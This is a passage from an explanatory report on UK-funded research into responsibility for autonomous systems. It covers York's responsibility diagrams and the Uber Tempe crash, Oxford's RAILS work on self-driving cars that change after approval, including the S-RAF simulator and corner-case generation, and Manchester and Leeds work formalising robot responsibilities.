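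The ship's owner could have had the cameras maintained and probably could have foreseen that neglecting them would make a collision more likely. Porter and colleagues conclude that the owner plausibly meets the conditions for moral attributability. Whether the owner also deserves blame depends on whether it fell short of a duty or standard. Its civil liability depends on whether it breached a duty to inspect and maintain the cameras. It might also face prosecution in Britain for having a dangerously unsafe ship.

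The manufacturer decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe to install. It had control over this decision unless somebody was acting under duress, but whether it met the knowledge condition is harder to judge. Porter and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer had reason to foresee that the software's inability to recognise every obstacle was serious enough to kill people. They leave the question open, yet say that the manufacturer plausibly meets the conditions for moral attributability, without explaining how they settled the doubt. The manufacturer is also the only actor with a solid arrow for liability, but only because Porter and colleagues assume in their example that a lawyer has won a product liability claim against it.

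They assume that the software developer, the sensor maker and the communications provider each had a legal duty. They ask whether each breached it, for instance whether the sensor maker had allowed for salt water, but reach no verdict. They add that tracing the software's failure to a particular person or company could be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to sue over the cameras, and a court could then award compensation for salt on a lens without examining the software.

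### Two case studies

Ryan and colleagues applied the same ideas to a real accident and to a medical program. Their diagrams also include resources, such as data and software tools, so that an analyst can trace the effects of a poor resource. The analyst then tests each occurrence against guidewords, which the team adapted from earlier work on safety and responsibility. This means checking whether the task is missing, late, incorrect or only partly done, and whether it belongs to the wrong person, to two people at once or to somebody who already has too much to do.

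The accident took place in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Ryan and colleagues drew partly on the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and with each change it lost the record of her path, so it could not predict where she was going. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted.

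The first diagram shows everyone's tasks before the crash, and the second marks what went wrong with them. The software's warning was late, and Uber had not analysed the risks sufficiently or done enough to check that drivers were paying attention. These failures left the driver as the last protection against a danger that others should have reduced. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on its civil liability.

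One of the moral verdicts is doubtful. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but only causally responsible for the inadequate risk analysis. They reason that the analysis was possibly not voluntary, because people at the company feared for its survival and staff were discouraged from raising safety concerns. Such pressure might excuse an engineer, but it is a much weaker excuse for the company, which discouraged its own staff from speaking up.

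The team was itself developing the medical program, which uses patient records to predict whether someone with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within the next six months. The clinician can overrule its prediction. Here there was no accident to explain, so Ryan and colleagues used the guidewords to look for possible problems in advance.

Ryan and colleagues found that nobody was responsible for checking the software tools used to build the program. They also found that gaps in the training data, which many clinics had collected over the years, could make predictions worse for some patients. They proposed that the developer check the data and compensate where possible. Most of the other remedies fell to the clinician, who would discuss the prediction with the patient, consult the program's explanation of it and follow the patient's progress.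 They acknowledge that this could lengthen consultations and overload clinicians, who would carry more risk because of a tool meant to help them. They worry that clinicians will become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for failures that began elsewhere.

This is the more useful of the two studies because it found a problem with the team's own plans while there was still time to change them, but it is not independent evidence that the method works. Ryan and colleagues say expert and peer review has validated their work to some degree, but that they still need to show it can find and alleviate real responsibility problems. Comparing the diagram with what happened in a later accident would be a stronger test, but they rightly say they cannot ethically cause one.

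### Where the method stops

A team using the method can close some gaps but only identify others. For example, if nobody has the task of checking the software tools, the team can assign it to someone. This may also help with moral responsibility, because a person whose job is to look for a danger will find it harder to say later that nobody could have foreseen it.

Matthias's learning machine is a harder case, because moral attributability requires, among other things, control and knowledge, and he thought nobody would meet those conditions. When nobody does, the diagram will show a chain of causes with no morally responsible person at the end. Porter and colleagues write that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless we allow it to "simply evaporate". That is a reason to want a responsible person, but it does not show that one exists. They also leave open how much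 engineers must do to make a system safe when it can never recognise every obstacle.

Good records could even make a moral gap easier to see. Ryan and colleagues expect their analysis to help engineers show that they took proper care, and perhaps defend themselves after an accident. This is fair to the engineers, but if every actor has a record of proper care and somebody still dies, the records together support the conclusion that nobody is to blame. The victim's family might still get compensation through product liability law.

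The method also has no rule for dividing responsibility among several actors who each meet a condition weakly. Suppose six companies each had a little control over a ship and could have foreseen a small part of the danger. All six would count as causes, because the causal test has a low threshold, and the analyst could draw a dashed arrow from each to the deaths. Porter and colleagues accept that responsibility is often a matter of degree, and suggest giving more weight to actors who had more control. They mention several ways philosophers have tried to measure causal contributions, but do not choose one. Ryan and colleagues leave stricter criteria for moral responsibility to future research and warn that the judgements may be highly subjective.

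It therefore matters who does the analysis. Ryan and colleagues want teams of experts to do it, including clinicians, software engineers, safety specialists and lawyers. Porter and colleagues hope that company managers, public officials and students will use the framework too. Neither article requires the analysts to be independent of the company whose system they are examining, although a company has an obvious interest in drawing as few arrows to itself as possible. Porter, Habli and colleagues were more careful in their work on ethics assurance, where they recommended including the most vulnerable groups in decisions about how to share out a system's benefits and risks, with an independent party, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on course. Ryan and colleagues left Herzberg out of their diagrams of the Tempe crash because she had no task to perform, but said they would consider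 how to include such people in future.

The team does not appear to have published a full responsibility assurance case. In January 2024, less than six months before the grant was due to end, Ryan and colleagues were still planning to develop a framework for building their diagrams into safety assurance cases. Porter and colleagues' 2025 article contains the definitions, conditions and notation that a responsibility assurance case would need, but no argument that the allocation of responsibility for a particular system is sufficient and complete. The nearest thing to a worked assurance argument is the ethics assurance template, which Porter, Habli and colleagues illustrated with an imaginary driverless taxi service. Its main claim is that using the service would be ethically acceptable, which does not establish who would be responsible if a taxi hit somebody.

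## Oxford, and Manchester with Leeds: systems that change, and responsibility made formal

York's diagrams show who is responsible for what at a particular time. They go out of date if the system keeps learning or receives new software every few months. The Oxford-led project, RAILS, studied this problem, mainly in self-driving cars. The Manchester and Leeds project, Computational Agent Responsibility, did more abstract work on responsibilities that a machine could act on.

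### A car that changes after approval

Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute led RAILS. The other investigators were Marina Jirotka at Oxford, Jack Stilgoe at University College London, Jo-Ann Pattinson at Leeds and Richard Hawkins at York. The Responsible Technology Institute listed the self-driving company Oxbotica, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard and Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, among the partners. The project ran for the 30 months that UKRI had set, according to the University of Oxford's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*.

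Kunze told Riley that the team was looking at both internal changes in the system itself, for instance when it learns from new data, and external changes in its surroundings.

Suppose a regulator approves a self-driving car in March after testing it in one city. In June the manufacturer releases a software update to stop the car braking hard for plastic bags. In September the council paints a new kind of cycle lane. In November the car mistakes a cyclist in the new lane for litter and hits her. The regulator tested neither the new software nor the new lane. The manufacturer tested the update only on roads without the new lane, and the council knew nothing about the software.

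This is probably not a responsibility gap, although it looks like one, because the manufacturer chose to release the update and could have tested it again when the roads changed. The main failure is that nobody had the job of checking the new software on the new lane, and York's method is good at finding unassigned jobs like this. The case is harder if the car changed its own braking rules as it drove. Then nobody chose the change or had an obvious occasion to test it, and Matthias's argument about learning machines applies much more strongly.

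RAILS was to cover both cases, in drones as well as cars. It built on RoAD, an earlier TAS project about responsibility and the data from self-driving cars. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS)*, the new project would extend that work to processes such as risk assessment and learning. The team promised a "map" of responsibility based on public and expert views, a cloud-based system for evaluating causal responsibility, an assurance case for systems that learn after release, and a framework for governing them.

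### What people expect of a self-driving car

The team began work towards the map by interviewing experts. The interviews brought out preconceptions about responsibility that the team wanted to discuss with its partners, so in June 2022 it held a workshop at Worcester College, Oxford. Oxbotica, AWS, Addleshaw Goddard and another company, Imperium Drive, took part.

According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Responsible AI*, much of the discussion was about the belief that machines don't make mistakes. Designers expect their products to fail sometimes, but the public may not. The Institute's example is the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people who ran local post offices faced court cases because the accounting software supposedly could not be wrong. The Institute fears that people who expect perfection will lose trust in self-driving cars after the first accidents. The Post Office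 case also suggests a danger that matters more for responsibility, which is that the nearest human gets the blame if everyone assumes the machine worked. In a self-driving car, that could be the safety driver.

The workshop also discussed cost. The Institute argues that requiring self-driving cars to be safer than cars with human drivers may make them too expensive for most people, including the elderly and disabled people who could benefit most. It treats this requirement as a form of the belief in infallibility, but the two standards are very different, because a car could be much safer than a human driver and still have accidents that somebody must answer for.

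The Institute would like self-driving cars to become "boring", as flying has. People trust airlines while knowing that aircraft sometimes crash, and the Institute puts this down partly to common safety standards, openness about errors and a "no-blame" culture in which staff can admit mistakes. That culture conflicts with Vallor and Vierkant's view that other people's anger and blame help us to become more responsible, since airlines seem to have improved by protecting staff from some of that blame. The two views can be reconciled if the airline still answers to passengers while its mechanics can report a loose bolt without fear.

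The Institute did not report how many people the team interviewed or how many came to the workshop. Its account of what the public believes appears to come from experts and companies, while the promised map was to draw on the public's views as well. The team was still analysing the workshop, an early step towards the map, when the Institute wrote.

### Testing driving software in a simulator

A system for evaluating causal responsibility could rerun an accident with one thing changed. If the car hits the cyclist when running the June software but stops in time when running the March software, the update was a cause of the accident.

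The team built a tool that could do part of this job. *S-RAF* (Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues, 2024) uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to test how well driving software copes when things go wrong. The team wanted a common test because companies often invent their own measures, which makes it hard for regulators to compare vehicles. Four of the five RAILS investigators were among the authors, and the code is public.

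They call driving software robust if it keeps performing well under disturbances, without collisions or breaches of traffic rules. The simulator creates the disturbances as follows:

| Problem | What the simulator does |
| --- | --- |
| Dirt, leaves or snow on a camera | Blacks out part of the image |
| Dirt on the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers | Removes the readings from one region |
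| Faulty camera | Scatters black and white dots over the image |
| Broken lidar beam | Deletes all the readings from that beam |
| Errors in position, motion or speed sensors | Adds a random amount between −*N* and *N* to each reading |
| Bad weather or rare events | Adds rain, debris or a pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place |

For a dirty camera, let *M*(*x*, *y*) be 1 where dirt covers the point (*x*, *y*) of the image and 0 elsewhere. The simulator multiplies the brightness of each point by 1 − *M*(*x*, *y*), so the covered points turn black and the rest are unchanged.

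The basic measure of driving is the driving score, *D* = *R* × *P*. *R* is the percentage of the route the car completes, and *P* is a penalty score that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction, such as running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route with a penalty score of 0.6 has a driving score of 48.

Omeiza and colleagues tested three programs, LBC, NEAT and InterFuser, on one complicated route with junctions and many other road users. They chose one program from each of the 2020, 2021 and 2022 rounds of a public competition, taking the highest scorer whose developers had published enough for others to run it. Using published programs is a sensible way to try out a test, but it doesn't show whether car companies would submit their own software.

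The team also estimated each program's carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the kilowatt-hours of electricity it used by the emissions per kilowatt-hour of local electricity. The result depends partly on where the computer is, so the same program will have a lower estimate in a region with more wind power.

In May 2023 Kunze described plans for a "responsible AI index" that would cover transparency, robustness and sustainability. Omeiza and colleagues assessed transparency, including whether developers had released their code, but left it out of the indicators because the assessment was too subjective.

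None of these measures shows who or what is responsible for an accident. Omeiza and colleagues define responsible AI as a conscious effort to develop and use AI in ways that maximise its benefits and minimise its risks. This definition is close to responsible research and innovation, which UKRI had steered applicants away from. The Oxford Robotics Institute describes RAILS as "founded in a responsible innovation approach".

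Even so, S-RAF could help trace the causes of a crash. An investigator could run the same route with a clean camera and a dirty one, and if the car crashed only with the dirty one, the dirt would be a cause. In York's imaginary collision at sea, a lawyer suing the ship's owner would want to know whether the salt covering the ship's cameras was a cause. The investigator would still have to find out who should have cleaned the camera.

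A simulator's usefulness also depends on the situations it includes. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few of the rare and dangerous ones, which engineers call "corner cases". In *CC-SGG*, Drayson, Panagiotaki and colleagues (2023) used funding from the RAILS grant to train a program that turns ordinary scenes into corner cases. It represents each scene as a network of road users and lanes, joined by links such as "in front of" or "at a safe distance".

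If a cyclist is approaching in the opposite lane, for example, the program estimates the probability that each possible link belongs in a dangerous version of the scene. It might replace the safe distance between car and cyclist, which the team set at 10 metres, with an unsafe one of 1.5 metres. The simulator then times the cyclist's movements so that the car and cyclist reach the chosen spot together.

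Drayson and colleagues set aside a tenth of their scenes to test the program, which predicted the links in them with 89.9% accuracy. Of the links it predicted, 84.2% were correct, and it found 88.8% of the actual links. They then tested five driving systems on the generated scenes, four of them variations of CARLA's own, and report that the scenes put the systems in critical situations.

The accuracy figure is a weaker answer to open-ended change than it looks. The training scenes came from the CARLA competition, from an American classification of crashes and from motorway situations that the team had devised. High accuracy therefore means that the program can reproduce kinds of danger that people already knew about, but it might never generate a change like the new cycle lane.

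Such a program could still affect who is to blame, because a manufacturer that can generate thousands of dangerous scenes overnight ought to foresee more of them.

### Keeping an approval up to date

Hawkins led the work on assurance. Kunze told Riley that it dealt with how changes in the surroundings or the software affect an assurance case. In the cyclist example, the June update would undermine the March tests as evidence that the car detects cyclists in time, but not the evidence about its door locks. If the case records which claims depend on which parts of the car, the manufacturer can repeat only the tests that the update affects.

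A car that learns all the time is a harder case, because no single update triggers a new test. The manufacturer could let the car collect data on the road but change its behaviour only in batches, after tests. This would turn lifelong learning into a series of updates, with somebody deciding to release each one. It would also lose some of the benefit of learning, since the car could not adapt at once to a new danger.

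For governance, the team was considering a driving test for autonomous vehicles that would draw on both the simulator and the assurance case. Kunze said the team was comparing ways to judge a vehicle by its performance and by the process behind it. He also thought regulators might need to decide how often to check a vehicle, perhaps yearly or after each software update.

Neither timetable would have been enough in the example. A yearly test in March would have missed the June update. A test after the update would have covered the new software but not the cycle lane, which did not exist yet. A workable scheme would also need someone who watches for changes in the roads and can order a new test. Kunze was describing plans about halfway through the grant, so his account does not show that the team completed the assurance case or the governance framework.

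### Responsibilities that a machine can act on

The Manchester and Leeds team wanted machines to keep track of responsibilities themselves. It included the computer scientists Michael Fisher and Joe Collenette at Manchester and the philosophers Helen Beebee and Sarah Moth-Lund Christensen at Leeds. On its project page, the team argues that simple ethical labels such as "right" and "wrong" are not enough to capture complex decisions by machines. It aimed for a framework that was "philosophically justifiable, effectively implementable, and practically verifiable".

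The last of these demands refers to formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system behaves as required in every situation that a model of it allows, not just those that somebody has tested.

Collenette and colleagues described a model of this kind in *Prospective Responsibility for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots, called agents, that act in the same surroundings. Prospective responsibility covers what an agent must take care of in future, as when a babysitter is responsible for a child this evening. In the model, a responsibility can include tasks to complete, properties to maintain and smaller responsibilities to fulfil. It affects the agent's goals and priorities as circumstances change.

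One way to write a responsibility is *R* = (*T*, *M*, *S*), where *T* is a set of tasks, *M* a set of properties and *S* a set of smaller responsibilities. An agent fulfils *R* if it completes every task in *T*, keeps every property in *M* true and fulfils every responsibility in *S*.

For example, for a hospital robot on the night shift, *T* contains one task, to deliver medicines by ten o'clock. *M* contains one property, that the battery stays above 20%, so that the robot can always move out of the way in an emergency. *S* contains the responsibility for a safe corridor, which has its own task (report spills) and its own property (the fire door stays clear).

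At ten to ten the battery is at 25%, and the delivery would use 10%. If the robot sets off, the battery will fall to 15% and *M* will fail. If it recharges first, the medicines will be late and *T* will fail. A robot whose only goal is delivery would set off at once, but one that checks its actions against *R* can detect the conflict and ask another robot to take the medicines while it recharges.

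The definition alone does not determine what the robot should do if no other robot is free, so somebody at the hospital has to decide whether late medicine is worse than a low battery. The definition also leaves open whether the robot is still responsible after it hands over the medicines. A nurse who delegates a delivery may have a duty to check that it arrived, and a programmer would have to add such a duty to the robot's list.

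Engineers could then check, for every combination of battery level and delivery in a model of the robot, that it never starts a trip that would leave it with 20% or less. This would not show that 20% is the right limit, or that *R* includes everything that matters to patients.

The approach could help with the problem RAILS studied, because *R* can stay the same while the software changes, and engineers can check each new version against it. But Omeiza and colleagues point out that formal verification is hard to scale to the large neural networks that driving software often uses. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University presented a possible solution at *Formalising Responsibility*, the workshop the Computational Agent Responsibility project held in Manchester in September 2023. Dignum proposed translating moral values into precise rules for a system's inputs and outputs, then monitoring whether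 the system follows them. The monitor does not depend on the system's internal workings, so it could stay in place as the system learns.

### Who caused the collision?

After an accident, people also need a backward-looking definition of responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), by a separate team in Toulouse, distinguishes causal from agentive responsibility. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if its actions were in some way a cause of it. Agentive responsibility also requires the agent to have known that its actions could or would lead to that outcome.

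Researchers can make "in some way a cause" precise by asking what would have happened if agent *i* had acted differently. Suppose *i* did *a*, the other agents did *b*, and *ω* followed. Agent *i* has passive causal responsibility for *ω* if it could have done something else, *a*′, and *ω* would not have followed had the others still done *b*. It has active causal responsibility if *a* made *ω* certain whatever the others did, and *i* could have prevented *ω* by acting differently.

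Suppose two hospital robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Each can go or wait, and both go, so they collide. Either robot could have prevented the collision by waiting while the other went, so both have passive responsibility. Neither has active responsibility, because neither could cause a collision alone. If the first robot's sensors detected the second robot but the second's sensors were broken, only the first has agentive responsibility.

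A robot can also reason like this before it moves, and wait because going could make it responsible for a collision. But if both robots do the same, they will wait at the doorway all night while the patients go without their medicines. So besides avoiding responsibility for harm, a machine needs responsibilities like those in *R*, which give it reasons to act.

Two other speakers at the workshop addressed problems that the York team had left open. Brian Logan of the University of Aberdeen proposed measuring an agent's degree of responsibility by its strategic power, roughly its ability to affect the outcome. This might help divide responsibility among several companies that each had a little control, though a powerful company is not always the one that behaved worst. Hein Duijf of Utrecht University presented results indicating that no set of conditions on individuals, expressed in a well-established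 logic of action and obligation, can explain a group's obligations. Porter and colleagues hold that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. Duijf's results make it less obvious that an account of each employee's duties will yield an account of the company's, but they don't refute Porter and colleagues, since they concern obligations in one logic.

### Can a program be morally responsible?

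The main objection to the formal approach is that a program can track its duties without being morally responsible for anything. A calendar that reminds an accountant of a tax deadline is not to blame if the return is late. The hospital robot does much more than a calendar, but it is hard to see why having more duties would make it a suitable target for blame.

Pekka Mäkelä of the University of Helsinki raised this problem at the team's workshop. He accepted that a program capable of bearing moral responsibility would offer a "neat solution" to responsibility gaps, but questioned whether trying to write one was fruitful. He preferred to formalise human responsibilities through institutional rules that give people roles and tasks. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* takes a similarly cautious approach, treating agentive responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral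 responsibility. It does not formalise moral responsibility because philosophers disagree so widely about what it requires.

The objection does little to weaken Collenette and colleagues' model, because prospective responsibility is about what an agent has to do, and a robot can have a delivery to make even if nobody could fairly blame it for failing. This is compatible with York's view, since Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can have tasks but not moral responsibility.

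The drawback of this defence is that a model of what the robot has to do cannot by itself close a responsibility gap, but it can narrow the search for a responsible person. If the robot did everything in *R* and a patient still came to harm, the fault may lie in *R*, and investigators can question the people who wrote and approved it. If the robot ignored part of *R*, they can examine the software and question those who verified it.

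That search becomes much harder if the robot can rewrite *R* as it learns, which brings back Matthias's problem of control. *Learning autonomous systems, relevant differences, and the control condition on moral responsibility* (Beebee and Christensen, 2025), by two members of the Leeds team, examines how the control condition applies to machines that learn. The *American Philosophical Quarterly* accepted the article in July 2025, after the grant had ended.
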